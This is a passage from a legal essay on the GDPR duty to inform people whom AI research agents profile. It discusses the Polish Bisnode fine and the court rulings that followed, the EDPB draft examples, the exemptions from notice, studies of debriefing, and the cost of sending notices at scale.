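The analogy mostly works against the user of an agent. A developer that trains a model has no interest in any particular person, and the text is just as useful without the names. A research agent is given a person's name, and someone will usually act on what it finds. Its data therefore resemble those in Example 3 much more than those in Example 2. One difference favors agents, because an employer can delete a dossier the next day, whereas the EDPB notes that a developer cannot easily remove personal data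 from a trained model.

The EDPB took comments on the draft until October 30, 2026. No final version had appeared by early December, so the examples may still change.

### The Bisnode case

The best-known dispute about disproportionate effort comes from Poland, where the data-protection authority, UODO, imposed its first GDPR fine in March 2019 on a company that sold reports on businesses. UODO's *Decision ZSPR.421.3.2018* (2019) omits the company's name, but the authority later identified it as Bisnode, now part of Dun & Bradstreet.

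Bisnode copied data on sole traders from public registers. Its database covered about 3.59 million people who were running a business or had suspended one, and another 2.33 million who had given theirs up. On April 27, 2018, a month before the GDPR began to apply, the company sent a notice to every e-mail address it had, a total of 902,837 messages. UODO counted 682,439 people as informed. Bisnode put a full notice on its website for everyone else.

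| Contact details Bisnode held | People | What Bisnode did |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | 682,439 | Sent individual notices |
| Mobile number only | 181,142 | Public notice only |
| Postal address only | 6,490,226 | Public notice only |

UODO therefore put the number of people left uninformed at 6,671,368. That is more than the number of sole traders in the database, so the figure probably includes some partners and board members of companies, whom the order did not cover.

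By September 2018, 12,630 people had objected, about 1.9% of those informed. The press release the EDPB published for the Polish authority, *First fine imposed by the President of the Personal Data Protection Office* (2019), says that more than 12,000 objected out of about 90,000 informed, which would be over 13%. The decision's figures do not support that rate.

The objection rate was 1.9%, so most people probably either did not mind or did not read the e-mail. At the same rate, more than 120,000 of the people who were not informed would have objected, but they could not because they did not know that Bisnode had their data.

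Bisnode argued that individual notice would take disproportionate effort. It estimated that registered letters would cost 33,749,175 zloty, or 5.20 zloty for each person for whom it had only a postal address. That total was 97% of its 2018 revenue of 34,778,450 zloty. The company said the effort might force it to leave Poland. It added that its data were public, narrow in scope and unlikely to harm anyone, and pointed to an earlier case in which the authority had accepted a notice on a website.

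UODO replied that Bisnode already had the addresses, unlike the company in the earlier case, which had used a register that did not contain them. The GDPR does not require registered mail, as long as the controller can prove that it gave the information. UODO ordered Bisnode to notify everyone in the group within three months and fined it 943,470 zloty (about €220,000). It found no actual damage to anyone, but it treated the company's wish to save money as an aggravating factor, because a firm that makes its living from personal data should budget for informing people.

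The order to notify was by far the more expensive part of the decision, since the fine was less than 3% of what Bisnode said the letters would cost. UODO's answer on cost is incomplete because the decision does not estimate the price of ordinary letters. They are cheaper than registered ones, but 6.5 million of them still need paper, printing and postage. Bisnode earned about 4.60 zloty per record in 2018, less than the price it gave for one registered letter. A company that earns so little per record can argue that the duty threatens its whole business. UODO in effect replied that the business had depended on not telling people.

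#### What the Polish courts decided

Bisnode took the case to the Voivodeship Administrative Court in Warsaw, which ruled on December 11, 2019. The court agreed that the company had to notify people who were running a business or had suspended one. It annulled the part of the order covering former traders, because UODO had not checked whether Bisnode could reach them. It also annulled the fine, since the amount depended on how many people the company had failed to inform.

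Bisnode had only limited success in the part of the ruling on former traders, for whom it had argued it had no current addresses. According to UODO's *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision* (2023), the Warsaw court pointed out that the GDPR requires controllers to keep data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. UODO therefore had to examine whether the company was processing these people's data lawfully before it decided whether the company could inform them. A controller that argues its addresses are out of date may also have to justify keeping the records.

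Bisnode appealed against the part it had lost, and Poland's Supreme Administrative Court (Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny) dismissed the appeal on September 19, 2023 (*III OSK 2538/21*). The court went further than UODO, holding that the exemption serves processing in the public interest, such as archiving, research and statistics, and does not cover a company pursuing commercial aims. Neither the scale of the processing nor the cost of notice matters. Otherwise a company with millions of records could avoid the duty while a small one had to bear its full cost, and people in larger databases would have less protection.

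The court also rejected Bisnode's view that the effort of notifying people should be weighed against the harm of not notifying them, reasoning that failing to inform people already harms them. The public origin of the data did not help Bisnode, because the law requires traders to enter their details in the register, and they do not agree to commercial reuse by doing so. Bisnode also argued that a Polish statute on reusing public-sector information expressly provided for it to obtain the data. The court disagreed because the cited provision contained no measures to protect the people concerned.

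After these rulings, the order to notify active and suspended traders stood, but UODO had to reconsider its decision on former traders and the fine. UODO's announcement that the judgment upheld its decision is easy to misread, because the appeal did not cover the Warsaw court's annulment of the fine.

The Supreme Administrative Court's decision is easier to defend than its reasoning. Bisnode held the addresses, sold the data and had e-mailed people only where doing so cost almost nothing. But the court's claim that scale is irrelevant conflicts with recital 62, which names the number of data subjects as a factor. The court also excluded commercial processing from the exemption, which conflicts with the EDPB's Example 2, where an AI developer may use it. Finally, it refused to consider the effect on people, which is part of the test that the Working Party and the EDPB apply.

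The court's best argument is about large and small companies, and the EDPB does not really answer it in its draft. Bisnode had asked the court to refer these questions to the Court of Justice, including whether sending millions of letters counts as disproportionate effort if it could bankrupt the sender. The Polish judges saw no need, so the most useful question in the case never reached the Court of Justice, which could have settled it for the whole EU.

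### Does Article 11 excuse a search for contact details?

Article 11 of the GDPR may seem to help a controller that knows someone's name but has no address, because it spares controllers from gathering more data just to identify someone. Controllers also need not answer requests for access, correction or deletion from people they cannot identify, unless those people supply information that identifies them.

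Article 11 applies only if the controller's purposes do not require it to identify the person. That condition fits a developer holding many unsigned forum posts and an agent that scores and discards search snippets about people who share the name it is researching.

Article 11 does not fit a dossier. The employer in case B and the sales firm in case C must know who each person is, or the research is useless to them. Somebody whose name, job and employer are on file is already identified, so Article 11 does not excuse them from looking for that person's e-mail address. Any excuse must come from the test of disproportionate effort.

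UODO took that approach in its 2019 *Bisnode* decision. The company's database also included shareholders and board members, whose addresses do not appear in the public registers. UODO thought having to search for those addresses elsewhere "could mean" disproportionate effort, but it did not decide the point. At the time, such a search meant people working through other registers and directories.

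An agent makes the same search much easier. Paleka and colleagues' agent worked out a home address that the volunteer believed was not online, so a controller with a similar tool will struggle to argue that a work e-mail address is too hard to find. As agents improve, the claim that individual notice takes disproportionate effort becomes weaker for controllers who use them.

A controller should limit how far it searches for contact details. Finding out where someone lives to tell them about a two-line entry in a sales database would be a greater intrusion than the entry. A sensible rule is to use any contact details the agent finds during its research, then try public professional ones, and stop before searching for private addresses. After sending the notice, the controller can delete any address it collected only for that purpose.

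The present approach also creates a bad incentive for companies to delete contact details. Bisnode lost largely because it had kept the addresses, and a company that had deleted them would have had a better case. In the EDPB's Example 2, a developer benefits from avoiding data that identify people, which protects those people. Deleting the e-mail address and keeping the name protects nobody, so a regulator would have good reason to disregard the deletion.

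### Cases B and C

The two cases can be set beside the EDPB's examples:

| | Example 2 | Example 3 | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands or millions | 5,000 | 200 | 50,000 |
| Data | Up to 20 years old | Last two years | Mixed, but the person is reachable now | Current jobs |
| Direct identifiers | None | Names, e-mail addresses, participant numbers | Names and full CVs | Names, job titles, employers |
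| Means of contact | Not necessarily | For everyone | For everyone | For most |
| Individual notice | Not required | Required | Required | Required for most at least |

In case B, the employer cannot argue that individual notice would take disproportionate effort. It has an e-mail address for each of the 200 applicants, and the agent can fill in most of each notice from its log. Failing to notify applicants would also have a serious effect, since the page helps decide who gets an interview. If an e-mail bounces, the employer can try the telephone number on the CV.

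In case C, the sales firm must e-mail everyone whose address it has. The list is ten times longer than the one in Example 3, but an automated e-mail takes about the same effort for 50,000 people as for 5,000. The effect on them is much smaller than in case B, because a name, a job title and an employer reveal little and the likely consequence is an unwanted offer. That would help the firm if notice took a lot of effort, but here it takes almost none.

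The firm has a better argument for not notifying the several thousand people whose contact details the agent did not find. Under the Supreme Administrative Court's reading, the firm cannot use the exemption at all. Under the EDPB's test, it might, because it would have to look for each address and the data are not very revealing. But the firm knows where these people work and can write to them there. At Bisnode's price, 4,000 letters would cost about €5,000, which is hard to call disproportionate for a company that plans to earn money from the list.

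The simplest solution is to delete the entries for people the firm cannot contact. The firm intends to send offers, so it usually has no use for data about someone it cannot reach. The possibility that an address will turn up later is a weak reason to keep personal data, and a weaker reason not to tell the person.

When the EDPB says the balance concerns the whole dataset, it is warning controllers against weighing single pieces of data one at a time. It does not suggest that difficulty reaching some people excuses silence toward the others, so the firm would be stretching the EDPB's words if it argued that the unreachable people make notice to all 50,000 disproportionate. UODO also treated people with known addresses separately from those without.

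The size of a dataset depends on which searches are counted together. A recruitment agency that researches 200 people for each of 1,000 vacancies could describe the result as one dataset of 200,000. It makes more sense to assess each vacancy separately, since each group has its own purpose and deadline. Otherwise a company could make the exemption easier to claim by running more searches.

This matters most for the provider in case A. If it is a controller for the research, it owes the landlord a notice, and sending one message takes little effort. But the provider runs such searches for millions of users, and if the dataset is everything its users have asked about, it includes a vast number of people in scattered chats. The provider could argue that it keeps the reports briefly and shows them only to the user who asked. Against the exemption, it processes names and often finds contact details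 on the same pages. Neither the EDPB's draft nor the Polish judgments settle the matter, and I think this is where providers are most likely to rely on the exemption. Apart from the effort involved, a notice would also reveal to the landlord that somebody had looked into him.

### Bystanders

Suppose each of the 200 pages in case B mentions two other people, such as a former manager or a co-author. The employer would then owe up to 400 more notices to people who have not applied, and the agent may have found no way to contact them. Disproportionate effort is the most convincing argument here. The closest example is the Working Party's hospital, where relatives also appear in a file about someone else and the hospital takes no decision about them.

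The balance still depends on what the agent recorded. Recording that an applicant "gave a talk with J. Novak in 2024" has almost no effect on Novak. But recording that the applicant's former manager faced a harassment complaint could harm the manager if the employer ever deals with him, and he may want to contest it. He is also probably easy to find, since the agent identified his job.

An employer can avoid most of the problem by removing information about bystanders from the page before anyone reads it. Deletion doesn't undo the collection, but it leaves so little effect on the person that individual notice would be disproportionate. The employer should then say in its public notice that the agent may come across information about other people and how quickly it deletes that information. If the employer keeps a passage about a bystander because it matters to the hiring decision, it should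 tell that person, since using the passage justifies the effort of notifying them.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would relax the duty to inform under Article 13 but leave Article 14 unchanged. A controller would not have to inform someone with whom it has a clear and limited relationship, such as a tradesman's customer, if its activity is not data-intensive and it can reasonably assume that the person knows who it is and why it wants the data. This relief would not apply if the controller passes the data to other recipients, transfers them outside the EU, takes automated decisions covered by Article 22 or creates a high risk. The proposal would also add an exemption to Article 13 for scientific research when notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

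These changes would do little for the companies in the three cases. The sales firm collects nothing from the people on its list, so Article 13 does not apply to it. The employer in case B does collect CVs from applicants, but it sends data from them to an outside agent provider, which the Working Party considers a recipient. Among agent users, the changes would mainly help scientists whose agents interview people.

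The narrower definition of personal data, which the member states rejected, would have affected notice more, because notice is required only for personal data. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that companies in the same chain could then disagree about whether the same dataset was personal. In case B, the provider might decide that its coded logs were not personal data while the employer decided that they were.

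The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) came out in February, and the member states were on their fourth draft of the GDPR changes by June, when the Council's *Presidency Note* (2026) explained the latest revisions. Their agreed position of October 21 (ST 14756/26) adds an amendment on standards for replacing names with codes, as White reports. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects controversy because the position would also free personal data for AI training. Permission to train on personal data would not automatically exempt a developer from the duty to tell people about it.

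The Parliament has been slower. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores MEPs on privacy. *Digital Omnibus*, an article by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament paused its negotiations because of disagreements within its largest group, the European People's Party. That may delay the Parliament's position, planned for February 2027. Articles 13 and 14 apply as they stand until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

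## When notice would defeat the research or hurt someone

A company may have a good reason not to notify people it has researched, even when it can reach them all, because the notice itself would do damage. If a bank tells a customer that it has reported him for suspected money laundering, he can move the money before the police act. Article 14(5) exempts some of these cases, and national law exempts others. A broader objection is that notice often does more harm than good, which would count against the duty even where no exemption applies.

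### Notice that would defeat the purpose

The last part of Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty if notice would probably make it impossible to achieve the objectives of the processing, or would seriously impair them. The Article 29 Working Party gives the example of Bank B warning Bank A, in another member state, about a suspicious transfer to one of Bank A's account holders. The law on money laundering requires Bank A to pass the information to the authorities and makes it a crime to tip off the account holder, so Bank A need not notify him. It should still tell all customers, when they open an account, that it may process their data to combat money laundering.

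According to the Working Party, a controller must show that providing the information in Article 14(1) would by itself nullify its objectives. This is stricter than the article, which requires only serious impairment. The source of the data falls under Article 14(2), so a company willing to disclose the research but not its informant needs a different ground for withholding the source.

The processing must also be fair and have a legal basis. Otherwise, a company could define its objective as learning about someone without their knowledge, and any notice would defeat that objective. As when notifying people would take disproportionate effort, the controller must still publish a notice and protect people in other ways.

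Most claims under this ground are weaker when an agent compiles the information, because it works quickly. A detective may need to follow someone for weeks, and telling that person on the first day would ruin the investigation. An agent can finish a profile in minutes, usually weeks before notice is due, so the controller has to show that notice would ruin something it still plans to do, such as securing evidence or making a secret bid. Paragraph 5 applies only "where and in so far as" its conditions hold, so the controller should notify the person once those conditions end.

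### Legal duties and professional secrecy

Article 14(5)(c) covers data that EU or national law expressly requires the controller to obtain or disclose. The Working Party's example is a tax authority that must collect employees' salary details from their employers. As Medina explained in her opinion in *Másdi*, the exemption seems to be based on the assumption that people already know enough about the collection because of the law itself. That assumption is optimistic because few people read tax legislation, but the exemption's conditions limit the harm. The law must address the controller directly, make the collection mandatory and protect the people concerned. The controller should also tell people that it collects data under that law, unless the law forbids this.

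Agent research will rarely meet these conditions. A law that requires a bank to identify its customers does not expressly require it to read their social media. If the bank has an agent do so, it needs another ground for not telling them about the extra research.

Article 14(5)(d) waives notice for data that must remain confidential under a duty of professional secrecy. In the Working Party's example, a patient tells her doctor that she and several close relatives have the same genetic condition. The doctor now holds health data about the relatives, but telling them would reveal what the patient said in confidence. A controller relying on this exception must show that the duty of secrecy applies to it directly and prevents it from giving the required information.

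A law firm whose agent researches a client's opponent has an arguable case for withholding notice, because notifying the opponent could reveal that the client had consulted a lawyer. Whether the firm may do so depends on the national rules for lawyers. A confidentiality agreement between two companies is not enough, because the duty of secrecy has to come from EU or national law.

### Private detectives and national exceptions

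Article 23 allows the EU and its member states to restrict the duty further, for ten listed objectives that include preventing crime and protecting other people's rights. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and people must have a right to learn of it unless that would defeat its purpose. A controller needs a specific provision of EU or member state law, not just Article 23 itself, and according to the Working Party should be able to show how that provision applies to it.

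The IPI, Belgium's professional body for estate agents, used private detectives to investigate people it suspected of breaking the profession's rules, and took the detectives' findings to court in Charleroi. It argued that detectives could not do their job if they had to notify the people they investigated. Belgian law had exceptions for journalists, the police and a center for missing children, but none for detectives. In *Institut professionnel des agents immobiliers (IPI) v Geoffrey Englebert* (2013), decided under the old directive, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether states had to make an exception for detectives.

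The Court held that states may create such exceptions but need not, and that Belgium could have exempted detectives who work for a body like the IPI. It also corrected the Belgian judges, explaining that the directive required immediate notice only when detectives collected data from the person under investigation. The GDPR has the same rule.

An agent might collect information directly from its target, for instance by posing as a customer to question a shop owner. In his guide to Article 13 of the GDPR, *Information to Be Provided Where Data Are Collected from the Data Subject*, Thomas Helbing writes that covert collection from the person is unlawful unless a restriction under Article 23 allows it.

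Belgium's law on private investigations, passed on May 18, 2024, postpones notice in some cases and waives it in others. According to Jones Day's *Belgium Adopts New Act on Private Investigations* (2025), it bars investigators from using deceit or consulting non-public personal data. An agent that queries databases of leaked data would probably break the second rule. Investigators must also keep a file with a chronological overview of everything they did, which for an agent is much the same as a source log.

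The investigator has a month after the last step to send the employer a report. The employer then has 30 days to decide whether to use it, according to Mondaq's *The New Private Investigations Act*. If the employer decides not to use the report, it must be destroyed at once. If the employer decides to use it, the target and any other identifiable person must be told who the controller is, why it processed their data and when the investigation began and ended. Mondaq's article says the investigator sends this information, while Bird & Bird's *New Restrictions on Belgian Employee Investigations* says the employer does.

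A target may not hear about the investigation until two months after its last step. Somebody whose report the employer discards may never hear about it, but no report remains that could harm them. That is a reasonable compromise when an employer suspects an employee of theft. It would be a poor one for routine research on job applicants, because the employer could base a decision on the report and then discard it.

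The law also applies to an "internal service". *Loi réglementant la recherche privée* (2024), published by Belgium's interior ministry (SPF Intérieur), defines this as a service that a person or company sets up for its own structural use in private investigations. A human resources department that regularly has an agent investigate staff could qualify. Employers have until December 16, 2026 to adopt internal rules on investigations. The rules should cover the possible methods, the data investigators may consult and how long they keep them, according to Securex's *Private investigation law*. An employer that wants to use an agent would do well to name it in those rules.

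### Journalism

Article 85 requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Where necessary, they must exempt journalistic, academic, artistic and literary work from rules including the duty to inform. In *IPI*, the Court noted that the directive obliged states to provide exceptions for journalism but made those for detectives optional.

National law sets the details of the exemption, so a reporter may have a complete exemption in one country and a limited one in another. The exemption depends on the purpose of the research. A newspaper can rely on it when its agent investigates a minister, but not when the same agent screens applicants for a job in the accounts department. If the woman in case A posts her report to warn other tenants, national law also decides whether that counts as journalism.

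### Which research can stay secret

| Research with an agent | Ground for silence | When notice is due |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer checks one claimant whom it suspects of faking an injury | Impairment, while she could destroy evidence | Once the insurer has secured the evidence |
| The insurer checks every claimant | None | Within the normal limits, with an announcement in the claim form |
| A reporter investigates a public official | National journalism exemption | Depends on national law |
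| A company secretly plans to buy a business and researches its directors | Impairment, while the plan is secret | When the directors learn of the plan |
| An employer researches 200 applicants (case B) | None | Within the normal limits |
| A woman checks whether a man who abused her lives nearby | None needed, because of the household exemption | She owes no notice |

The insurer's reason for secrecy may end within hours, once the agent has saved the claimant's public posts, because she can no longer destroy that evidence by deleting them. The insurer might want to keep monitoring her posts, but that is surveillance, and it would have to show that this is fair. If the insurer announces that it checks all claimants, it does not reveal whom it suspects, and it may discourage false claims.

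When a buyer secretly researches the managers of a company it may acquire, a notice to them would have to give the purpose of the research, and revealing the possible purchase could end the deal. The buyer can still publish a general statement that it researches the managers of companies it may acquire. This ground for withholding notice covers only research that the deal requires, so the secrecy of the bid would not justify an agent collecting information about a director's divorce.

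A woman who uses an AI assistant to look up a former partner she fears needs no exemption from Article 14, because her purpose is private and she keeps the answer to herself. But if the company that runs the assistant is a controller, it may have to notify him, and he might guess who was looking for him.

The provider could argue that notice would defeat its objective of answering such questions, because people in danger would stop asking them. But it usually cannot tell who is in danger, so it would have to withhold notice of most private searches. It would then also not notify a woman whose violent partner uses an assistant to find her after she has fled, although few people would gain more from a notice. No rule on notice can treat his search differently from one by a person in danger unless the provider knows who is asking.

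Refusing to look for a private person's home address would protect her better, but it would also turn away the first woman, who could still ask the police or a support service. Providers can build such refusals. When Chen and colleagues asked AI systems to profile consenting computer scientists, Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent refused every request, while none of the five assistants with ordinary web search refused. Newer models may respond differently.

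### Exposing the person who searches

A notice can expose less vulnerable people too. Suppose the provider in case A tells the landlord that someone has looked into his past disputes with tenants. If only four people have applied for the flat, he can guess who it was and choose somebody else.

The notice could describe the woman only as "a private user of our assistant". Fairness normally favors naming recipients, but here fairness to her favors withholding her name. The landlord could still guess who she is, or ask the provider for access to his data, and the provider would then have to decide how much to reveal.

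Notice is riskiest when a weaker party investigates a stronger one. In case B the employer is the stronger party, and the applicants already know that it is considering them. Notice exposes the employer only to questions about what it did, and allowing those questions is one purpose of the duty.

### Alarming people who can do little

An e-mail about a dossier will upset some recipients. If they can't do anything about the dossier, one could argue that the notice only makes them unhappy. Chen and colleagues analyzed a social-media case in which AI search tools had combined students' data without permission. The case drew 2,159 comments, in which people expressed feelings of violation and helplessness. People who comment on a scandal are probably more upset than most, so the comments illustrate the distress but don't show how common it is.

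In a separate survey of 60 people, Chen and colleagues found that opinions on whether searching public information invades privacy ranged from "not an invasion" to "severe invasion". Participants considered conclusions assembled from many sources more invasive than single facts. A notice that lists the agent's conclusions will therefore probably cause more distress than one that mentions only a web search, but the person most needs to check those conclusions.

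The researchers concluded that people in this position want to know what is exposed, where it came from and how serious it is. They can learn where the information came from and some of what is exposed from an Article 14 notice, especially if the controller attaches the dossier. They also learn how to object and whom to ask for a correction, so they are less helpless than if they heard about AI profiling only in the news.

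### What people do when told

Researchers who study people online face a similar problem. They often collect public posts without asking, and some debrief people afterwards by telling them about the collection and offering to remove their data.

In his Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Empirically Studying Research Ethics with Interface Designs for Debriefing Online Field Experiments*, Zong (2018) wanted to know how people would react to a debriefing. He sent public messages to 1,182 Twitter accounts that had recently received copyright complaints, inviting them to try a debriefing page and answer a survey about it. Depending on the week, he offered nothing, $3 or $5. The consent page drew about 3,300 views, but only three people clicked to log in, and none of them continued to the survey.

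These people were asked to imagine a debriefing, so their silence is weak evidence of how they would react to a real one. Zong suggests other reasons for it, including that the survey took 10 to 15 minutes and required a Twitter login. The scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data broke in the same weeks.

Zong and his adviser, J. Nathan Matias, then debriefed people who really had been studied. On Twitter, they had counted accounts' daily posts before and after a copyright complaint. They mentioned each person in a public tweet that linked to a page with the person's data and a box to opt out. On Reddit, they had run an experiment with newcomers to a feminist discussion group, and sent each participant a private message with a similar link.

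| | Twitter, 2019 | Reddit, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People they tried to reach | 4,766 | 1,342 |
| Messages delivered | 3,631 | 1,177 |
| Logged in to see their data | 3 | 10 |
| Opted out | 1 | 3 |

On Reddit, 22 people also replied to the message. Some thanked the researchers, others swore at them, and many of the complaints were about the group's moderators. The university ethics board received no complaints about either study.

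These figures seem to support both sides. Hardly anyone was alarmed enough to complain, but hardly anyone used the notice either. Zong and Matias argue that the offer had moral value even if nobody took it up, because without it nobody would have had a choice. They also admit that they couldn't tell who had seen the message and ignored it. Someone who never saw it, they concede, is in much the same position as someone who never got it. Twitter had a filter that hid automated messages, so many people may not have seen theirs.

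The results apply only partly to dossiers. A daily count of someone's tweets has almost no consequences for them, while the dossier in case B helps decide whether an applicant gets an interview. The applicants in case B are also waiting to hear from the company, so they are more likely to open its e-mail than to read a tweet from a stranger. About 1.9% of the people Bisnode e-mailed objected, well above the opt-out rate in either study, although Bisnode's data came only from a public register. None of these notices was about an AI-written dossier, so any estimate of how many people would object is a guess.

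Letters about data breaches suggest that people's response also depends on what the notice offers. In 2015, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, and about a quarter recalled receiving a breach notice in the past year. When asked how they responded, 62% said they had accepted free credit monitoring, but only 11% said they had stopped dealing with the company. These people were mostly customers with an account to protect, unlike the strangers in case C, and they were describing their behavior from memory. Still, they seem to have acted when the letter gave them one easy thing to do. A notice about a dossier could make responding similarly easy by including a link for objecting and a copy of the page to correct.

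Notifying people does not make them approve of the research. Zong cites a study in which most Twitter users were unaware that researchers could use their public posts, and did not feel positively about it. In work by the political scientist Scott Desposato, adding a debriefing to a study without consent made no significant difference to how acceptable people found it. If applicants think an employer should not have read their old forum posts, the employer should not expect notice to change their minds.

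### Teaching people to ignore notices

If agents make research cheap and everybody complies with Article 14, people may receive so many notices that they stop reading them and miss the important ones. Someone who applies for 40 jobs could get 40 notices in a few months, along with many more from sales firms like the one in case C.

Ursic makes the related point that the GDPR's long list of required information gives people more detail but also burdens them with long, confusing texts. The Working Party warns of "information fatigue" and recommends concise, layered notices, with the main points first and the details behind a link. Such notices take less time to read, but people still receive just as many.

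Notice fatigue is a better argument against pointless research than against telling people about it. Sales firms would send many notices because they collect data about people they have no dealings with, and they could send fewer by researching fewer people. Unlike a cookie banner, an Article 14 notice does not block a page until the reader makes a choice. People can skip it and search their inbox for it later, for instance after an unexplained rejection.

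Still, the argument is somewhat persuasive for low-stakes research. If an agent stores only a name and a job title for a week, the person gains little from a separate e-mail. Article 14 requires one anyway, because sending it takes little effort.

### Collecting more data in order to notify

A controller needs an address to send a notice, so it might have to collect more data than the research required. It may also have to confirm that it has found the right person, since a stranger who received the notice by mistake would learn about someone else's dossier. It then keeps a record of whom it notified. If someone objects, it may have to keep their name on a list so that the agent does not research them again.

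These concerns are real but small compared with those the dossier raises. In cases B and C, the controller already has most of the addresses. The extra data are mostly names, addresses and dates, which a controller can store separately and make accessible only to the staff who handle objections. The concern is more serious when the agent would have to search for a private home address, which is a good reason not to begin that search.

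### Discouraging scrutiny

Notice may also discourage research that serves the public. The exemptions protect reporters and private individuals reasonably well, but not all groups that are neither. For example, a tenants' association might have an agent look into a landlord with 300 flats and a history of illegal evictions. The association cannot use the household exemption, and unless it plans to publish, its research may not count as journalism. It would normally have to notify the landlord within a month, which could deter it from doing the research if he has lawyers and it has none.

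The impairment ground might justify a delay while the association gathers evidence that the landlord could hide. It would not cover a general fear of his reaction. A state could create an exception under Article 23, but the *IPI* case shows that it does not have to. Of all the arguments against notice, this is the hardest to answer under present law.

The duty also discourages research that isn't needed. An employer that must tell 200 applicants what it looked up has a reason to research only the 15 it might interview, and not their families. The sales firm may decide that sending 50,000 notices is too embarrassing and buy advertising instead. In these cases, the GDPR protects people who never receive a notice, because nobody researches them.

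Withholding notice can also discourage people from speaking freely. The EDPB warns that large-scale scraping may make people feel watched and censor themselves, particularly if a model with web search can identify people who meant to write anonymously. Notice does not remove that fear and may add to it. Zong cites research in which people who knew about surveillance became less likely to read Wikipedia articles on topics they thought were being watched. An applicant who learns that an employer read her posts on a patients' forum may stop posting there.

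But the notice also lets her use the rights the Court had in mind in *Bara*, for instance to point out that someone else with her name wrote the posts.

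## Sending notices at scale: routes, costs and errors

A controller can usually send an Article 14 notice for a few cents, because it has the person's e-mail address or can easily find one. Checking that the address belongs to the person in the dossier costs much more. If the notice goes to the wrong person, a stranger learns about the research while the data subject remains uninformed.

### What counts as telling someone

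Under Article 12 of the GDPR, a notice must be concise, easy to find and in plain language, and the controller normally can't charge for it. Notices are usually in writing, which includes e-mail, though people may ask to hear the information instead.

Article 14 requires controllers to "provide" the information, which according to the Article 29 Working Party means taking active steps. The controller has to give people the text or lead them to it, for instance with a direct link or a QR code, so they don't have to search for it. If the sales firm in case C could e-mail people, it therefore can't inform them just by updating the privacy policy on its website, because they have no reason to look there.

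The message can be short if it links to the rest. The Working Party recommends that this first layer identify the controller, explain the purposes, describe the person's rights and cover whatever will affect the person most or surprise them. In case B, the agent's guess at how long an applicant would stay belongs in the e-mail, and the storage periods can go behind a link. The full notice should also be available in one place.

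Controllers should write notices for the people who will read them, and translate them if they target speakers of other languages. If the sales firm sells in Polish, it needs a Polish notice, and someone has to check the translation. Children have the same right to information as adults, but the controller may address the notice to the parents if the children are very young. An employer that kept a passage about an applicant's four-year-old would probably end up sending the child's notice to the applicant, which is another reason to delete the passage.

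The Working Party also suggests testing different ways of giving the information before going live. The sales firm could e-mail 500 people and count the bounces, replies and complaints before writing to the rest.

### Five routes

The cheapest route is to tell people when they first deal with the controller, as the employer in case B can do in its application form. The sales firm in case C can't do this, because the people on its list never approach it.

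E-mail is the obvious choice for everyone else whose address the controller has. Messages on a social network or forum are less reliable. About one in eight of the debriefings that Zong and Matias sent on Reddit, and one in four on Twitter, never arrived. A company would also have to send its messages privately, because a public tweet like theirs would reveal whom it had researched.

If a company sends the notice through a platform, the platform learns whom the company has researched and so becomes another recipient of the data. Some platforms restrict automated messages. A message that only paying members can open wouldn't count as notice, because the Working Party does not let controllers make the information conditional on a purchase.

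Letters reach people whose e-mail address is unknown, but they are slower. The Working Party accepts notice by telephone if the call covers the main points and the caller then sends the rest, for example by e-mail.

| Route | What the controller needs | Whom it reaches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | A relationship with the person | Everyone who applies or signs up | The form can't list pages the agent has yet to open |
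| E-mail | A current address | All applicants in case B, most people in case C | Spam filters, old addresses, namesakes |
| Platform message | An account and permission to send in bulk | Active users of that platform | Filters hide it, or the account belongs to someone else |
| Post | A home or work address | Most people with a known employer | Slow, and colleagues or relatives may open it |
| Telephone | A number and staff time | People who answer | Nothing in writing unless the caller follows up |

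### What the notices cost

A simple formula gives the approximate cost of notifying a group:

Cost = N × (s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + …) + T × w

N is the number of people to tell. Each s is the share of them that one route reaches, and the matching c is the price of one notice by that route. T is the number of hours staff spend checking, and w is the cost of each hour.

Deutsche Post plans to raise the price of a standard letter in Germany from €0.95 to €1.15 on January 1, 2027 (Nicolas, *Briefporto ab 2027*, 2026). The regulator has since allowed a significant increase (Rhein-Zeitung, *Behörde erlaubt deutlich höheres Briefporto*, 2026). At the planned price, and assuming 35 cents for paper, printing and an envelope, a letter would cost €1.50. For an e-mail, five cents should more than cover the sending service and the model that fills in the notice.

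An hour of work cost employers in the EU an average of €34.90 in 2025, ranging from €12.00 in Bulgaria to €56.80 in Luxembourg, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *EU labour costs climb 4.1% in 2025 amid stark country disparities*. At that average, one minute of checking costs about 58 cents, more than ten times as much as an e-mail.

In case B, the employer e-mails all 200 applicants. Suppose someone spends five minutes on each, checking the notice against the page and removing other people's details from the copy. Suppose also that each page mentions two bystanders and the employer decides to notify all 400. The agent has an e-mail address for half of them, a workplace address for a quarter and nothing for the rest. Each bystander takes ten minutes, even those the employer never reaches, because someone has to work out, for example, whether the J. Novak in a conference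 program is the J. Novak at the address.

In case C, suppose the firm e-mails 46,000 people and writes to the other 4,000 at their workplaces. Checking every entry by hand would take a very long time. For training data, the EDPB recommends testing whether e-mail addresses and telephone numbers have the correct format and checking random samples for accuracy. The firm does the same, spending three minutes on each of 1,000 sampled entries.

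| Group | People | Sending | Checking | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B, applicants | 200 | €10 | €582 | €592 | €2.96 |
| Case B, bystanders | 400 | €160 | €2,327 | €2,487 | €6.22 |
| Case C | 50,000 | €8,300 | €1,745 | €10,045 | €0.20 |

Checking makes up almost 95% of the cost in case B but only 17% in case C. Bystanders cost the employer about €12 per dossier, four times as much as applicants. The employer could save this money by removing bystanders from the pages before anyone reads them. In case C, the 4,000 letters take up 60% of the budget but go to 8% of the people.

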